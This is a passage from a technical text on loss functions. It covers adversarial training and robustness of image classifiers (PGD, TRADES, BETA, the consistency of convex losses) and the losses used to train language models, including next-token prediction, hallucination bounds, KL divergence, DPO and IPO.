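Brooks and colleagues conclude that initial ordinary training and the exponential penalty both increase robustness, but their AutoAttack results do not support this. The network with the best result on the single test failed on 99.9% of the images under the full AutoAttack battery, so the additions mainly made the single test less effective. Only DyART remained robust under the full battery, and it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 16 points.

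When Brooks and colleagues measured the distance more accurately in the simple method, by searching for the nearest boundary point instead of using the estimate, accuracy on the single test fell to 5.4% and AutoAttack accuracy stayed at zero. They suspect that DyART succeeds because it calculates the gradient of the distance properly. To save computation, the simple method treats the denominator of $R$ as a constant when it updates the weights. In a linear model, part of each update then only enlarges the weights, because doubling them doubles the numerator and the update ignores that the denominator doubles too. If the same happens in a deep network, the scores grow and a test based on cross-entropy loses the gradient it relies on, which would explain the 49.3%. Brooks and colleagues did not check this explanation, and their comparison covers only one network and one data set.

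### Changing the loss in adversarial training

DyART needs a search for every correctly classified training image, so it is closer to adversarial training (training on the worst-case loss) than to an ordinary loss. The choice between squared error and cross-entropy also makes some difference within adversarial training. Hu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images altered by up to 8/255, using either 3 or 7 search steps per image.

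| Loss | Search steps | Unaltered | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 3 | 86.9 | 37.1 |
| Squared error | 3 | 87.3 | 40.5 |
| Cross-entropy | 7 | 84.5 | 41.9 |
| Squared error | 7 | 84.5 | 44.8 |

Training with squared error instead of cross-entropy raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about 3 points without lowering accuracy on unaltered images. The comparison does not isolate the loss, because the networks trained with squared error also used a different surrogate to find the altered images. Hu and colleagues also do not report how much these results varied between runs. Raising the number of search steps from 3 to 7 helped more than changing the loss, adding 4.8 points with cross-entropy. Without adversarial training, the same network scored zero at this limit with either loss.

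## Training on the worst-case loss

Adversarial training leaves the loss function as it is but computes it on a different input. For each training example, the engineer searches for the allowed change to the input that raises the loss most, and trains on the changed input instead of the recorded one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a minimum over a maximum:

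$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is a change to the input and $S$ is the set of allowed changes, such as all those that move each pixel value by at most 8/255. The maximum is taken within each example and the loss is still averaged over examples, so this differs from minimising the largest error among the taxi rides. Mądry and colleagues trace such problems back to Wald, who in 1945 studied rules that minimise the maximum risk.

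A low value of this objective guarantees that allowed changes can cause mistakes on only a small fraction of the examples. A classifier that makes a mistake gives the correct class a probability of at most 0.5, so its cross-entropy on that input is at least $\log 2 = 0.693$. If the average worst-case loss is 0.069, an allowed change can cause a mistake on at most 10% of the examples. This guarantee requires the true maximum loss for each example, which nobody can compute exactly for a deep network.

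### The inner and outer loops

Training alternates between searching for the harmful change and updating the weights as usual. Mądry and colleagues used this method on CIFAR-10, where pixel values range from 0 to 255, and allowed each value to change by at most 8.

1. Start from a random point within the limit around the training image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move each pixel by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
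3. Move any pixel that is now more than 8 from its original value back to the limit. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the image has taken seven steps.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the altered image, and update the weights.

Steps 1 to 3 are the inner loop, the same PGD search that testers use. Each weight update takes eight gradient computations instead of one.

Step 4 treats the altered image as fixed, although a small change in the weights would also change which image is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the inner search finds the true maximum, because the gradient at the worst input then gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds exactly for the networks in the study, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily during training.

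Mądry and colleagues also tested how reliable the inner search is by running it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The searches ended at many different altered images, but the final losses were nearly equal, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other method relying on gradients of the loss would find inputs with a much higher loss. This evidence concerns only how high the cross-entropy can go. Tramèr and colleagues later showed, for other defences, that a search can maximise cross-entropy and still miss inputs that the model misclassifies.

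A weak search for altered images is not enough to make a network robust. When Mądry and colleagues replaced the seven small steps with a single large step, the network learned to handle the few altered images that this method produces but had no robustness under PGD. Small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same class, although they could learn the task from unaltered images. A wide network trained against PGD reached 87.3% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD test. The same architecture scored 95.2% on unaltered images after ordinary training.

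### A worst case with an exact solution

For a linear model, the inner maximum has a formula. A model with weights $(2, -1)$ gives the input $(1, 0.5)$, labelled $+1$, a score of $2 \times 1 - 1 \times 0.5 = 1.5$, which is also the margin. If each input number can change by up to 0.1, the most harmful change lowers the first number, whose weight is positive, and raises the second, whose weight is negative. The altered input is $(0.9, 0.6)$, and its margin is $1.8 - 0.6 = 1.2$. The logistic loss rises from $\log(1 + e^{-1.5}) = 0.201$ to $\log(1 + e^{-1.2}) = 0.263$.

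In general, a limit of $\varepsilon$ on each number lowers the margin by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, here $0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$. The worst-case logistic loss is therefore

$$\log\big(1 + e^{-(sy - \varepsilon \lVert w\rVert_1)}\big)$$

where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is that sum. The formula also allows a check of Danskin's theorem. Its slope with respect to the first weight is $-0.231 \times (1 - 0.1) = -0.208$. Holding the altered input fixed at $(0.9, 0.6)$ and differentiating the ordinary loss gives $-0.231 \times 0.9$, the same number.

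The sum of absolute weights resembles the penalty that can remove inputs from a model, but here it is part of the loss and has little effect on examples with large margins. This term can make the model ignore useful information. Suppose a third input is always 0.05 for one class and $-0.05$ for the other, so it identifies the class perfectly. Each unit of positive weight on it adds 0.05 to every ordinary margin, but an allowed change of 0.1 in the input can subtract 0.1. The worst-case loss is therefore lowest when the input has zero weight, although ordinary training would use it. A model that ignores many weak inputs like this will often be less accurate on unaltered data.

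### TRADES and the price of stability

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into two parts. The robust error is the share of examples that the model gets wrong under some allowed change. The natural error is the share that it gets wrong without any change. The boundary error is the share of examples that it gets right unchanged but that are close enough to the decision boundary for an allowed change to push them across it.

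The clinic's four patients show how natural error and boundary error add up to robust error. Two healthy patients have $x = 0$, and two ill ones have $x = 1$ and $x = 7$. Suppose a measurement can be off by up to 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 has no natural error, but three patients lie within 0.6 of it, so the boundary error and the robust error are both 75%. A threshold of 0.7 also has no natural error, and only the ill patient with $x = 1$ lies within 0.6 of it, so the robust error is 25%. The threshold of 0.5 is the maximum-margin solution, but it is a poor choice when the measurement error can exceed that margin.

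In this case robustness does not reduce accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues constructed an example in which it does. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, in bands of width $\varepsilon$ with alternating labels. The classifier that follows the bands makes no mistakes on unaltered inputs, but every input is within $\varepsilon$ of a border, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere has natural and robust errors of 50% each.

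Their method, TRADES, has a separate loss term for each part:

$$L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\delta \in S} L\big(f(x + \delta), f(x)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy on the unaltered input. The second replaces the label with the model's own prediction for the unaltered input, so it measures how far an allowed change can move that prediction. If the model mistakes a deer for a horse, the first term pushes it towards "deer", while the second only pushes it to give slightly altered versions of the photograph the same probabilities as the original. Engineers can also compute the second term on unlabelled images, since it doesn't use the label. The inner search has to start from a slightly shifted image because the slope of the second term is zero at the original.

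The weight $1/\lambda$ sets how strongly TRADES penalises changes in the model's output when the input is perturbed. As the weight approaches zero, TRADES becomes ordinary training. A very large weight favours a model that gives the same answer for every input, because no perturbation can change that answer. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several weights and tested each model against a 20-step PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 0.031, about 8/255. The table gives accuracies in percent.

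| Weight $1/\lambda$ | Unaltered | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 0.4 | 87.9 | 41.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 2 | 85.2 | 48.2 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increases accuracy under PGD by 18.2 points and lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 4.3. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds another 6.0 points under PGD and lowers accuracy on unaltered images by another 5.3. If accuracy is all that matters, a weight of 1 is better than 0.1 when more than 19% of images are altered, and a weight of 5 is better than 1 only when more than 47% are. On MNIST, an easier task, raising the weight across the whole range lowered accuracy on unaltered digits by only 0.25 points, at a limit of 0.1.

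With a larger network and a weight of 6, TRADES scored 84.9% on unaltered images and 56.6% under PGD, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. The PGD results predate AutoAttack and are probably too high. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023), Robey, Latorre and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with a TRADES weight of 5. Its best accuracy was 47.8% under a 40-step PGD test and 43.3% under APGD, the improved PGD test in AutoAttack.

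### Why a convex loss can fail

Adversarial training, like ordinary training, replaces the 0-1 loss with a surrogate. A surrogate is adversarially consistent if driving its worst-case risk to the minimum also drives the robust error to its minimum. In ordinary training, a convex loss is consistent if its slope at a margin of zero is negative. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that this condition is not enough when someone can alter the inputs, and that no convex loss of the margin is adversarially consistent for every data distribution.

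The difficulty lies with undecided inputs, where both classes are equally likely. For a loss $\phi$, the expected loss of giving such an input the score $s$ is the average of $\phi(s)$ and $\phi(-s)$. Adversarial consistency requires that some score brings this average below $\phi(0)$. Convexity rules that out in one line:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\phi(s) + \tfrac{1}{2}\phi(-s) \;\ge\; \phi\big(\tfrac{1}{2}s - \tfrac{1}{2}s\big) = \phi(0)$$

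When an input is equally likely to belong to either class, a score of zero is therefore always among the best. This does no harm without an adversary, because either answer is wrong half the time. Scores close to zero become dangerous when an adversary can alter the input, because an allowed change can reverse their sign.

In the standard counterexample, both classes are equally common and uniformly distributed over the same ball of radius $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is also the largest change an adversary can make to an input. The input contains no information about the class, so no model can do better than always predicting the same class, which is wrong 50% of the time. A model has a robust error of 100% if its score is $1/n$ everywhere except at the exact centre of the ball, where it is $-1/n$. An adversary can move any example labelled $+1$ to the centre, where the model predicts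 $-1$. Any example labelled $-1$ is either already away from the centre or can be moved away from it, and the model predicts $+1$ there.

The worst-case loss can be close to its minimum even when the adversary can cause a mistake on every example. Every example here has a worst-case margin of $-1/n$, so the average logistic loss is 0.744 for $n = 10$ and 0.6936 for $n = 1{,}000$. No model can go below $\log 2 = 0.6931$, because the one-line proof gives that as the minimum at every input even before the adversary changes the input. The surrogate risk therefore approaches its minimum as $n$ grows.

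A non-convex loss can avoid the failure. Meunier and colleagues proposed shifting a loss to the right by $\tau$, such as the sigmoid loss $1/(1 + e^{m})$, where $m$ is the margin. The table gives the expected loss at an undecided input, with $\tau = 2$ for the shifted version.

| Score | Logistic | Sigmoid | Shifted sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 1.127 | 0.500 | 0.741 |
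| 5 | 2.507 | 0.500 | 0.523 |
| 10 | 5.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The expected logistic loss is lowest at a score of zero. The plain sigmoid loss also fails, even though it is not convex, because its expected value is the same for every score. With the shifted sigmoid, the expected loss falls from 0.881 towards 0.5 as the score moves away from zero in either direction. Under this loss, the model with tiny scores has a loss above 0.88 in the ball, while a model that gives the same confident answer throughout the ball has a loss close to 0.5.

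Meunier and colleagues proved that shifted losses are calibrated, a property checked one input at a time. Calibration implies consistency in ordinary classification, but not with an adversary, because the best score at one input then depends on nearby inputs. Meunier and colleagues left the full proof of consistency open. Frank credits that proof to later work with Niles-Weed, which showed that the condition on undecided inputs is necessary and sufficient for consistency with an adversary, for the continuous, non-increasing losses covered by Frank's result on ordinary consistency.

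Some earlier disagreement about which losses qualify came from how papers defined a mistake. Meunier and colleagues point out that papers from 2020 and 2021 counted a score of exactly zero as wrong for both labels. If the only input is equally likely to have either label, a score of zero can minimise a convex loss, but it would count as wrong 100% of the time instead of 50%. No convex loss would then be consistent, even without an adversary.

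Like squared error on probabilities, the shifted sigmoid has a slope close to zero for badly wrong scores, which is a drawback in training. At a margin of $-5$, the slope's magnitude is 0.0009, compared with 0.993 for the logistic loss.

### When convex losses still work

The ball is an unusual data set because its two classes are identical. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) examines which distributions cause the failure. It shows that, for data with a probability density, a consistent convex loss is also adversarially consistent exactly when the best robust classifier is essentially unique. Two best classifiers count as the same if every classifier that matches them wherever they agree is also a best one. In the ball, "always $+1$" and "always $-1$" are both best, but they agree nowhere, and most mixtures of the two, including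 the classifier with the odd point at its centre, are much worse.

For a less artificial example, suppose a measurement is normally distributed with mean 0 in healthy patients and mean 4 in ill ones, with the same variance and equally many patients in each group. If an adversary can change each measurement by less than 2, half the distance between the means, the best robust classifier is essentially unique and convex losses work. If the adversary can change it by 2 or more, it can make the two groups coincide, so always answering "healthy" is as good as always answering "ill", and the guarantee no longer holds. If the groups have the same mean but different variances, convex losses work for any size of change.

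The implications for photographs are less clear, because Frank's methods for checking uniqueness apply only to a single input number, and extending them to more inputs remains an open problem. There is also a one-dimensional distribution for which the best ordinary classifier is unique but the best robust classifier is not, however small the allowed change. But if the classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, no altered input could have come from both, and every loss that is consistent in the ordinary sense and meets Frank's basic conditions is also adversarially consistent. Photographs probably come close to this case when $\varepsilon$ is 8/255, since people still recognise the altered images. The failure of convex losses is therefore unlikely to be the main reason image classifiers lack robustness.

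These results say nothing about how quickly the robust error falls, which was the subject of Frank's 2025 paper. When some classifier has no robust error, the bound is the one from the start of this section, in which the robust error is at most the worst-case loss divided by $\phi(0)$. A second bound covers data on which even the best classifier makes mistakes. It assumes that under the strongest attack on the best model, the probability of the class $+1$ is at least a distance $\alpha$ from one half at every input. The excess robust error is then at most

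$$\frac{3 + \sqrt{5}}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{\phi(0) - C^*\big(\tfrac{1}{2} - \alpha\big)}$$

times the excess worst-case loss, where $C^*(\eta)$ is the lowest expected loss when the class $+1$ has probability $\eta$. In one of Frank's examples, two separate groups of inputs have a 25% and a 75% chance of the label $+1$, so $\alpha = 1/4$. The factor is 20 for the logistic loss and 5.2 for the hinge loss. An excess logistic loss of 0.01 could therefore still allow 20 points of extra robust error. The factor $(3 + \sqrt{5})/2$, about 2.6, is absent from the corresponding bound for ordinary classification, and Frank suspects that it could be smaller.

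For a convex loss, the bound becomes useless as $\alpha$ approaches zero, but for the shifted sigmoid with $\tau = 2$, it holds with a factor of 6.9 for every distribution. A third bound applies to cases such as the overlapping bell curves, where some inputs are almost equally likely to belong to either class. It weakens as the allowed change approaches half the distance between the means and fails at that point.

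### A search that misses the mistake

With more than two classes, the inner loop can fail as well. Robey and colleagues give an example in which the altered input with the highest cross-entropy is classified correctly, even though another allowed version would be misclassified. Suppose there are 1,000 classes, the first is correct, and the search can reach two altered versions of an image.

| Altered image | Probability of correct class | Highest other probability | Prediction | Cross-entropy |
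|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.002 | 0.001 | correct | 6.21 |
| B | 0.499 | 0.501 | wrong | 0.70 |

A search that maximises cross-entropy chooses A. The model is almost completely uncertain about A but still ranks the correct class first, whereas it misclassifies B. Training then uses A, and a test based on this search would count the image as robust.

Robey and colleagues conclude that the two loops need different objectives. The outer loop should minimise an upper bound on the 0-1 loss, and cross-entropy serves that purpose up to a constant factor. The inner loop should look for actual mistakes. The standard objective is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, because both loops use the same quantity. Giving the loops different objectives makes the game non-zero-sum.

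Their inner search, called BETA (Best Targeted Attack), works in three steps.

1. For each wrong class $j$, search for the allowed change that makes the score of $j$ exceed the correct class's score by as much as possible.
2. Compare the results and keep the change with the largest difference.
3. Train on that altered input with ordinary cross-entropy.

If the largest difference is positive, the altered input causes a mistake. Otherwise, no allowed change does, provided every search found its true maximum. In the example, the difference between the logarithms of the two highest probabilities is $-0.69$ for A and $+0.004$ for B, so BETA selects B.

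*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) includes this work as a chapter and repeats its claim, which is too strong, that the two players must have different objectives to preserve the guarantees. The largest cross-entropy over all allowed changes, divided by $\log 2$, is still an upper bound on the robust error, so making it small is enough to prevent mistakes. The bound can be very loose, as image A shows, and a search that stops at A gives a tester a false result.

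The objection does not apply when there are only two classes. Cross-entropy then depends only on the margin and rises as the margin falls, so the change with the highest cross-entropy is also the one that brings the model closest to a mistake, or furthest past it. BETA would choose the same altered input as the standard method, and training would be identical. It would therefore also fail on the ball, because that failure comes from the convex loss in the outer loop, which a different inner search does not change. An engineer with 1,000 classes would still need more than a shifted loss of the margin.

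### What the revised search achieves

Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with BETA and several older methods, and tested each network in five ways at 8/255. The table gives, in percent, accuracy on unaltered images at the best checkpoint and the lowest accuracy across the five tests. The best checkpoint is the one that did best on validation data during training, and the last checkpoint is the network at the end of training. MART is another variant of adversarial training.

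| Training method | Unaltered | Lowest test result, best checkpoint | Lowest test result, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7 | 43.6 | 39.5 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6 | 43.3 | 41.0 |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.8 | 44.8 | 41.1 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4 | 44.3 | 44.1 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1 | 45.3 | 45.3 |

The older methods lose 2 to 4 points between the best checkpoint and the last, an effect known as robust overfitting, while BETA loses almost nothing. Robey and colleagues take this as a sign that the unsuitable inner objective causes robust overfitting. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from one architecture and one data set.

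The methods are nearly equal in robustness at the best checkpoint, which an engineer can find by stopping early with a validation set. There, 10-step BETA is 0.7 points more robust than PGD and 0.5 points less robust than MART. It is also 1.7 points more accurate than PGD on unaltered images. BETA needs more computation, though, because it runs one search for each wrong class, or nine per image for CIFAR-10 and 999 for ImageNet, while PGD runs only one.

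BETA performs better as a test. On nine strong models, its accuracy estimates were within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's, although it used one type of search with 30 steps and AutoAttack used four types with up to 100 steps and five restarts. The advantage seems to come from aiming at particular wrong classes rather than from BETA's own details. With the same 30 steps, a targeted version of APGD already in AutoAttack matched BETA or came slightly closer to AutoAttack on all nine models.

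### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

The nine models came from the top of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The best, a 2023 model by Wang and colleagues, classified 70.69% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly at 8/255. The record should now be at least that high, unless a stronger test has since lowered the model's score. In 2017, the network of Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% under the weaker PGD test.

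Network size accounts for more of the difference between these models than the changes of loss in Robey and colleagues' comparison would. Wang and colleagues' method scored 67.31% with a 28-layer Wide ResNet and 70.69% with a wider one of 70 layers. A 2021 method by Gowal and colleagues gained 2.7 points from the same change. Mądry and colleagues had similarly found that small networks could not fit the worst-case examples at all. The best of the nine models still fails on 29% of the images when an adversary may change each pixel by about 3% of its range.

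## Losses used to train language models

Engineers train a language model in several stages and change the loss between them, whereas they usually train an image classifier with one loss throughout. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text. Fine-tuning then uses example answers, people's choices between pairs of answers, or grades for answers the model writes itself.

### Predicting the next token

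Given the tokens so far, each a word or a piece of a word, a language model returns a probability for every token that could come next. The loss is cross-entropy, with the token that follows in the text as the correct class. Because this loss is strictly proper, its expected value is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

The loss does not depend on whether the text is true. Suppose that in the training data, the next word after "The capital of Australia is" is "Canberra" 60% of the time and "Sydney" 40% of the time. A model that assigns these words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an expected loss of 0.67, while one that assigns them 0.99 and 0.01 has a higher expected loss of 1.85, even though Canberra is the correct answer. A model trained on this data may give "Canberra" a higher probability when the prompt resembles an encyclopaedia, but only because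 the mistake is less common in encyclopaedias.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that one reason for further training is that a model should know about a misconception half of all people hold, but should not assert it in half of its answers.

### Why accurate probabilities produce false statements

Pretraining leads to false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true. Suppose the text often gives people's birthdays, and a prompt asks for the birthday of someone it never mentions. The best the model can do is give each date a probability of about 1/365. These probabilities are right, but if the model picks a date at random, the answer will be wrong 364 times out of 365. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid the error, but its cross-entropy would be infinite on any text that gives a date.

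Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) turn this into a general bound in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They divide all plausible statements into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. They then use the language model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Half of the test statements are valid ones from the training text, and half are errors drawn at random from $E$.

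1. Each error that the classifier accepts has a probability above $1/|E|$. The share of all errors that it accepts is therefore at most the total probability the model gives them.
2. The classifier rejects valid statements with a probability of $1/|E|$ or less. The model gives these at most $|V|/|E|$ in total. If the text puts more probability than that below the threshold, and the model matches the text's total to within $\delta$, the model must be giving the rest to errors.
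3. Adding the two kinds of mistake gives

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where err is the probability that the language model generates an error and $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the classifier's error rate. Generating only valid statements is therefore at least as hard as recognising them. The term $\delta$ measures one kind of miscalibration, and cross-entropy tends to make it small. It equals the size of the slope of the loss when all the probabilities above the threshold are scaled up together, so if $\delta$ is not zero, training can lower the loss further.

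For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate is at least roughly the share of training examples whose question occurs only once. This share estimates how often a new question will be about someone the text never mentions. In Kalai and colleagues' example, if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model (one that has only had pretraining) should get at least 20% wrong. Their theorem subtracts terms from this bound that shrink as the data grow. With the same 20% and $\delta = 0$, it guarantees an error rate of at least 8% for a million training examples and 18% for a hundred million.

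A finished system can still avoid hallucination. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers only from a database, and otherwise says "I don't know", never hallucinates, though it is a bad model of the text. The definition of an error also matters. The new bound generalises a 2024 paper by Kalai and Vempala. *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up to that paper, stresses that the 2024 framework does not define truth separately from the source of the text. Under that framework, if a model trained on Wikipedia produces a true statement that Wikipedia lacks, the statement counts as a hallucination.

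### The two directions of KL divergence

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions depends on their order:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The forward KL divergence is $\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ and the reverse is $\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, where $p$ is the target distribution and $q$ is the model's. Suppose the target gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and $q$ must be one of two imperfect approximations.

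| Guess | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 1.58 | 0.63 |

The forward direction weights each term by the target's probability. The lopsided guess gives only 0.01 to an answer that occurs 49% of the time, which alone adds $0.49\log 49 = 1.91$. The reverse direction weights each term by the model's probability, so an answer the model hardly ever gives adds almost nothing. The uniform guess does worse here because it puts a third of its probability on an answer to which the target gives only 2%, which adds 0.94.

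Both directions of the KL divergence are zero when the model matches the target exactly, so the choice between them matters only when the model can't match it or when training stops early. A model trained in the forward direction tends to cover everything in the target, including some answers it should not give. Trained in the reverse direction, it can settle on one good answer and drop the others.

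Next-token training minimises the forward divergence, because its cross-entropy loss equals that divergence plus the entropy of the text, which the model can't change. Fine-tuning on example answers normally uses the same loss. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reverse divergence as a penalty that keeps the new model close to a reference model, usually the one from the previous stage. If the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and the new model always gives the first, the reverse divergence is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, while the forward divergence is infinite.

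### Fine-tuning on example answers

After pretraining, cross-entropy is not always the best loss, even for imitating text. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with the loss $(1 - p^\alpha)/\alpha$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct next token. This is Zhang and Sabuncu's generalised cross-entropy, with $\alpha$ in place of $q$.

Li and colleagues compared ordinary cross-entropy, $-\log p$, with the loss $1 - p$ on tasks that differ in how well the model predicts the example answers before fine-tuning. One task is a set of puzzles in which the model reads words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters. The table gives the percentage of exact matches for the puzzles and average accuracy in percent for the other tasks.

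| Task and model | Average token probability before | Accuracy before | Trained on $-\log p$ | Trained on $1 - p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Mathematics, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | about 0.5 | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Puzzles, LLaMA-3.1-8B | about 0.01 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 0 | 35.2 | 0 |

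Much of the pattern has the same cause as the slow learning with absolute error on images, because $1 - p$ has almost no slope for improbable tokens. On the puzzles, nearly every token starts out improbable, so a model trained on this loss gets almost no useful signal. Qwen2.5-7B started with a score of 44.9 for similarity to the right answer, which fell to 10.2 after training with $1 - p$ and rose to 82.5 after training with $-\log p$.

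Training on improbable tokens seems to hurt performance in mathematics. When Li and colleagues kept $-\log p$ but left out every token with a probability below 0.2, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 38.2%, slightly better than with $1 - p$. They conclude that for a model with good prior knowledge, such tokens act mainly as noise.

They call the mathematical tasks "model-strong", although LLaMA-3.1-8B solved under 1% of the problems before fine-tuning. The label is based on how well a model predicts the worked solutions token by token, which is easier than finding them. A comparison that changes only the size of the model is better evidence for their account. On general instructions, $-\log p$ gave better answers than $1 - p$ with a 3-billion-parameter model, but worse answers with a 14-billion-parameter one.

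The loss $1 - p$ improves accuracy but distorts the model's probabilities, because it is not a proper scoring rule and is lowest on average when the model gives the most common token a probability of 1. An engineer who needs the probabilities afterwards would have to recalibrate them.

### Learning from preferences

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, assumes that each answer $y$ has a hidden reward $r(y)$ and that people prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability

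$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

In the usual form of RLHF, engineers train a reward model on recorded choices between pairs of answers with the loss $-\log P(y_w \succ y_l)$, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. This is the logistic loss, with the difference in reward as the margin. They then train the language model $\pi$ to maximise its average reward minus $\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. The best solution multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $r(y)$ is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

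Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, skips the reward model. They solve that formula for the reward, which gives $\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt and so cancels when two answers are compared. Let $h$ be the amount by which training has widened the gap between the two answers:

$$h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

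The DPO loss is then $\log(1 + e^{-\beta h})$. DiscoPOP, the loss that a language model found by search, is another function of the gap $h$.

The logistic loss never reaches zero, so if everyone prefers the same answer, no finite difference in reward minimises it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference of 100% requires an infinite difference. The weights of a linear classifier grow without limit on separable data for the same reason. An infinite difference in reward also outweighs the KL penalty, however large $\beta$ is.

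Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, which first appeared in October 2023, proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) to avoid this. Its loss is a squared error with a fixed target:

$$\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

Here $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$. Widening the gap beyond $1/(2\tau)$ raises the loss. *C2-DPO* (2025) restates IPO as classification with soft labels, in which a recorded choice counts as a preference of 62% instead of 100%.

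Suppose the reference model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two answers, $a$ and $b$. The table shows the probability of $a$ in the model that minimises each loss.

| Share who prefer $a$ | $\beta$ or $\tau$ | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1 | 0.999999 | 0.953 |
| 80% | 1 | 0.800 | 0.574 |
| 80% | 10 | 0.535 | 0.507 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 1 | 0.993 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.622 |
| 100% | 10 | 1 | 0.512 |

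With an 80% majority, both losses respond to the setting. With unanimity, only IPO does. (The columns are not comparable row by row. According to *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024), the squared loss is a second-order approximation to losses such as DPO's, and for the logistic loss this makes a given $\beta$ correspond to $\tau = \beta/4$ while the gap is still small.)

Unanimity is common in the data even where people disagree, because every pair looks unanimous if the data set records only one person's choice for it. A network shares its weights across all pairs, so conflicting choices about similar answers can still limit the gaps, but the DPO loss doesn't ensure this. Azar and colleagues think standard RLHF is less affected in practice because engineers regularise the reward model, which then underfits and never reaches the extreme rewards.

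Their experiments confirm the theory on very small problems. With three possible answers and each pair compared once, DPO ended up always choosing the winner at every value of $\tau$ they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference model as $\tau$ rose. They left tests on language models to later work. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) extends the theory to a version of IPO with risk-adjusted preferences. It shows that the loss changes only gradually as the model changes if those preferences are bounded, and uses this to argue that the results generalise beyond the training sample.

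### What a finite gap does not control

Both DPO and IPO depend on the two answers only through the gap between them, so the gap can widen while both answers become less likely. If the preferred answer falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and the rejected one from 0.10 to 0.001, $h$ rises from 0 to 3.9 and the DPO loss falls, even though 95% of the probability now lies on answers that nobody has compared. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) reports that several groups have seen DPO lower both probabilities in training, and constructs an example in which this provably happens.

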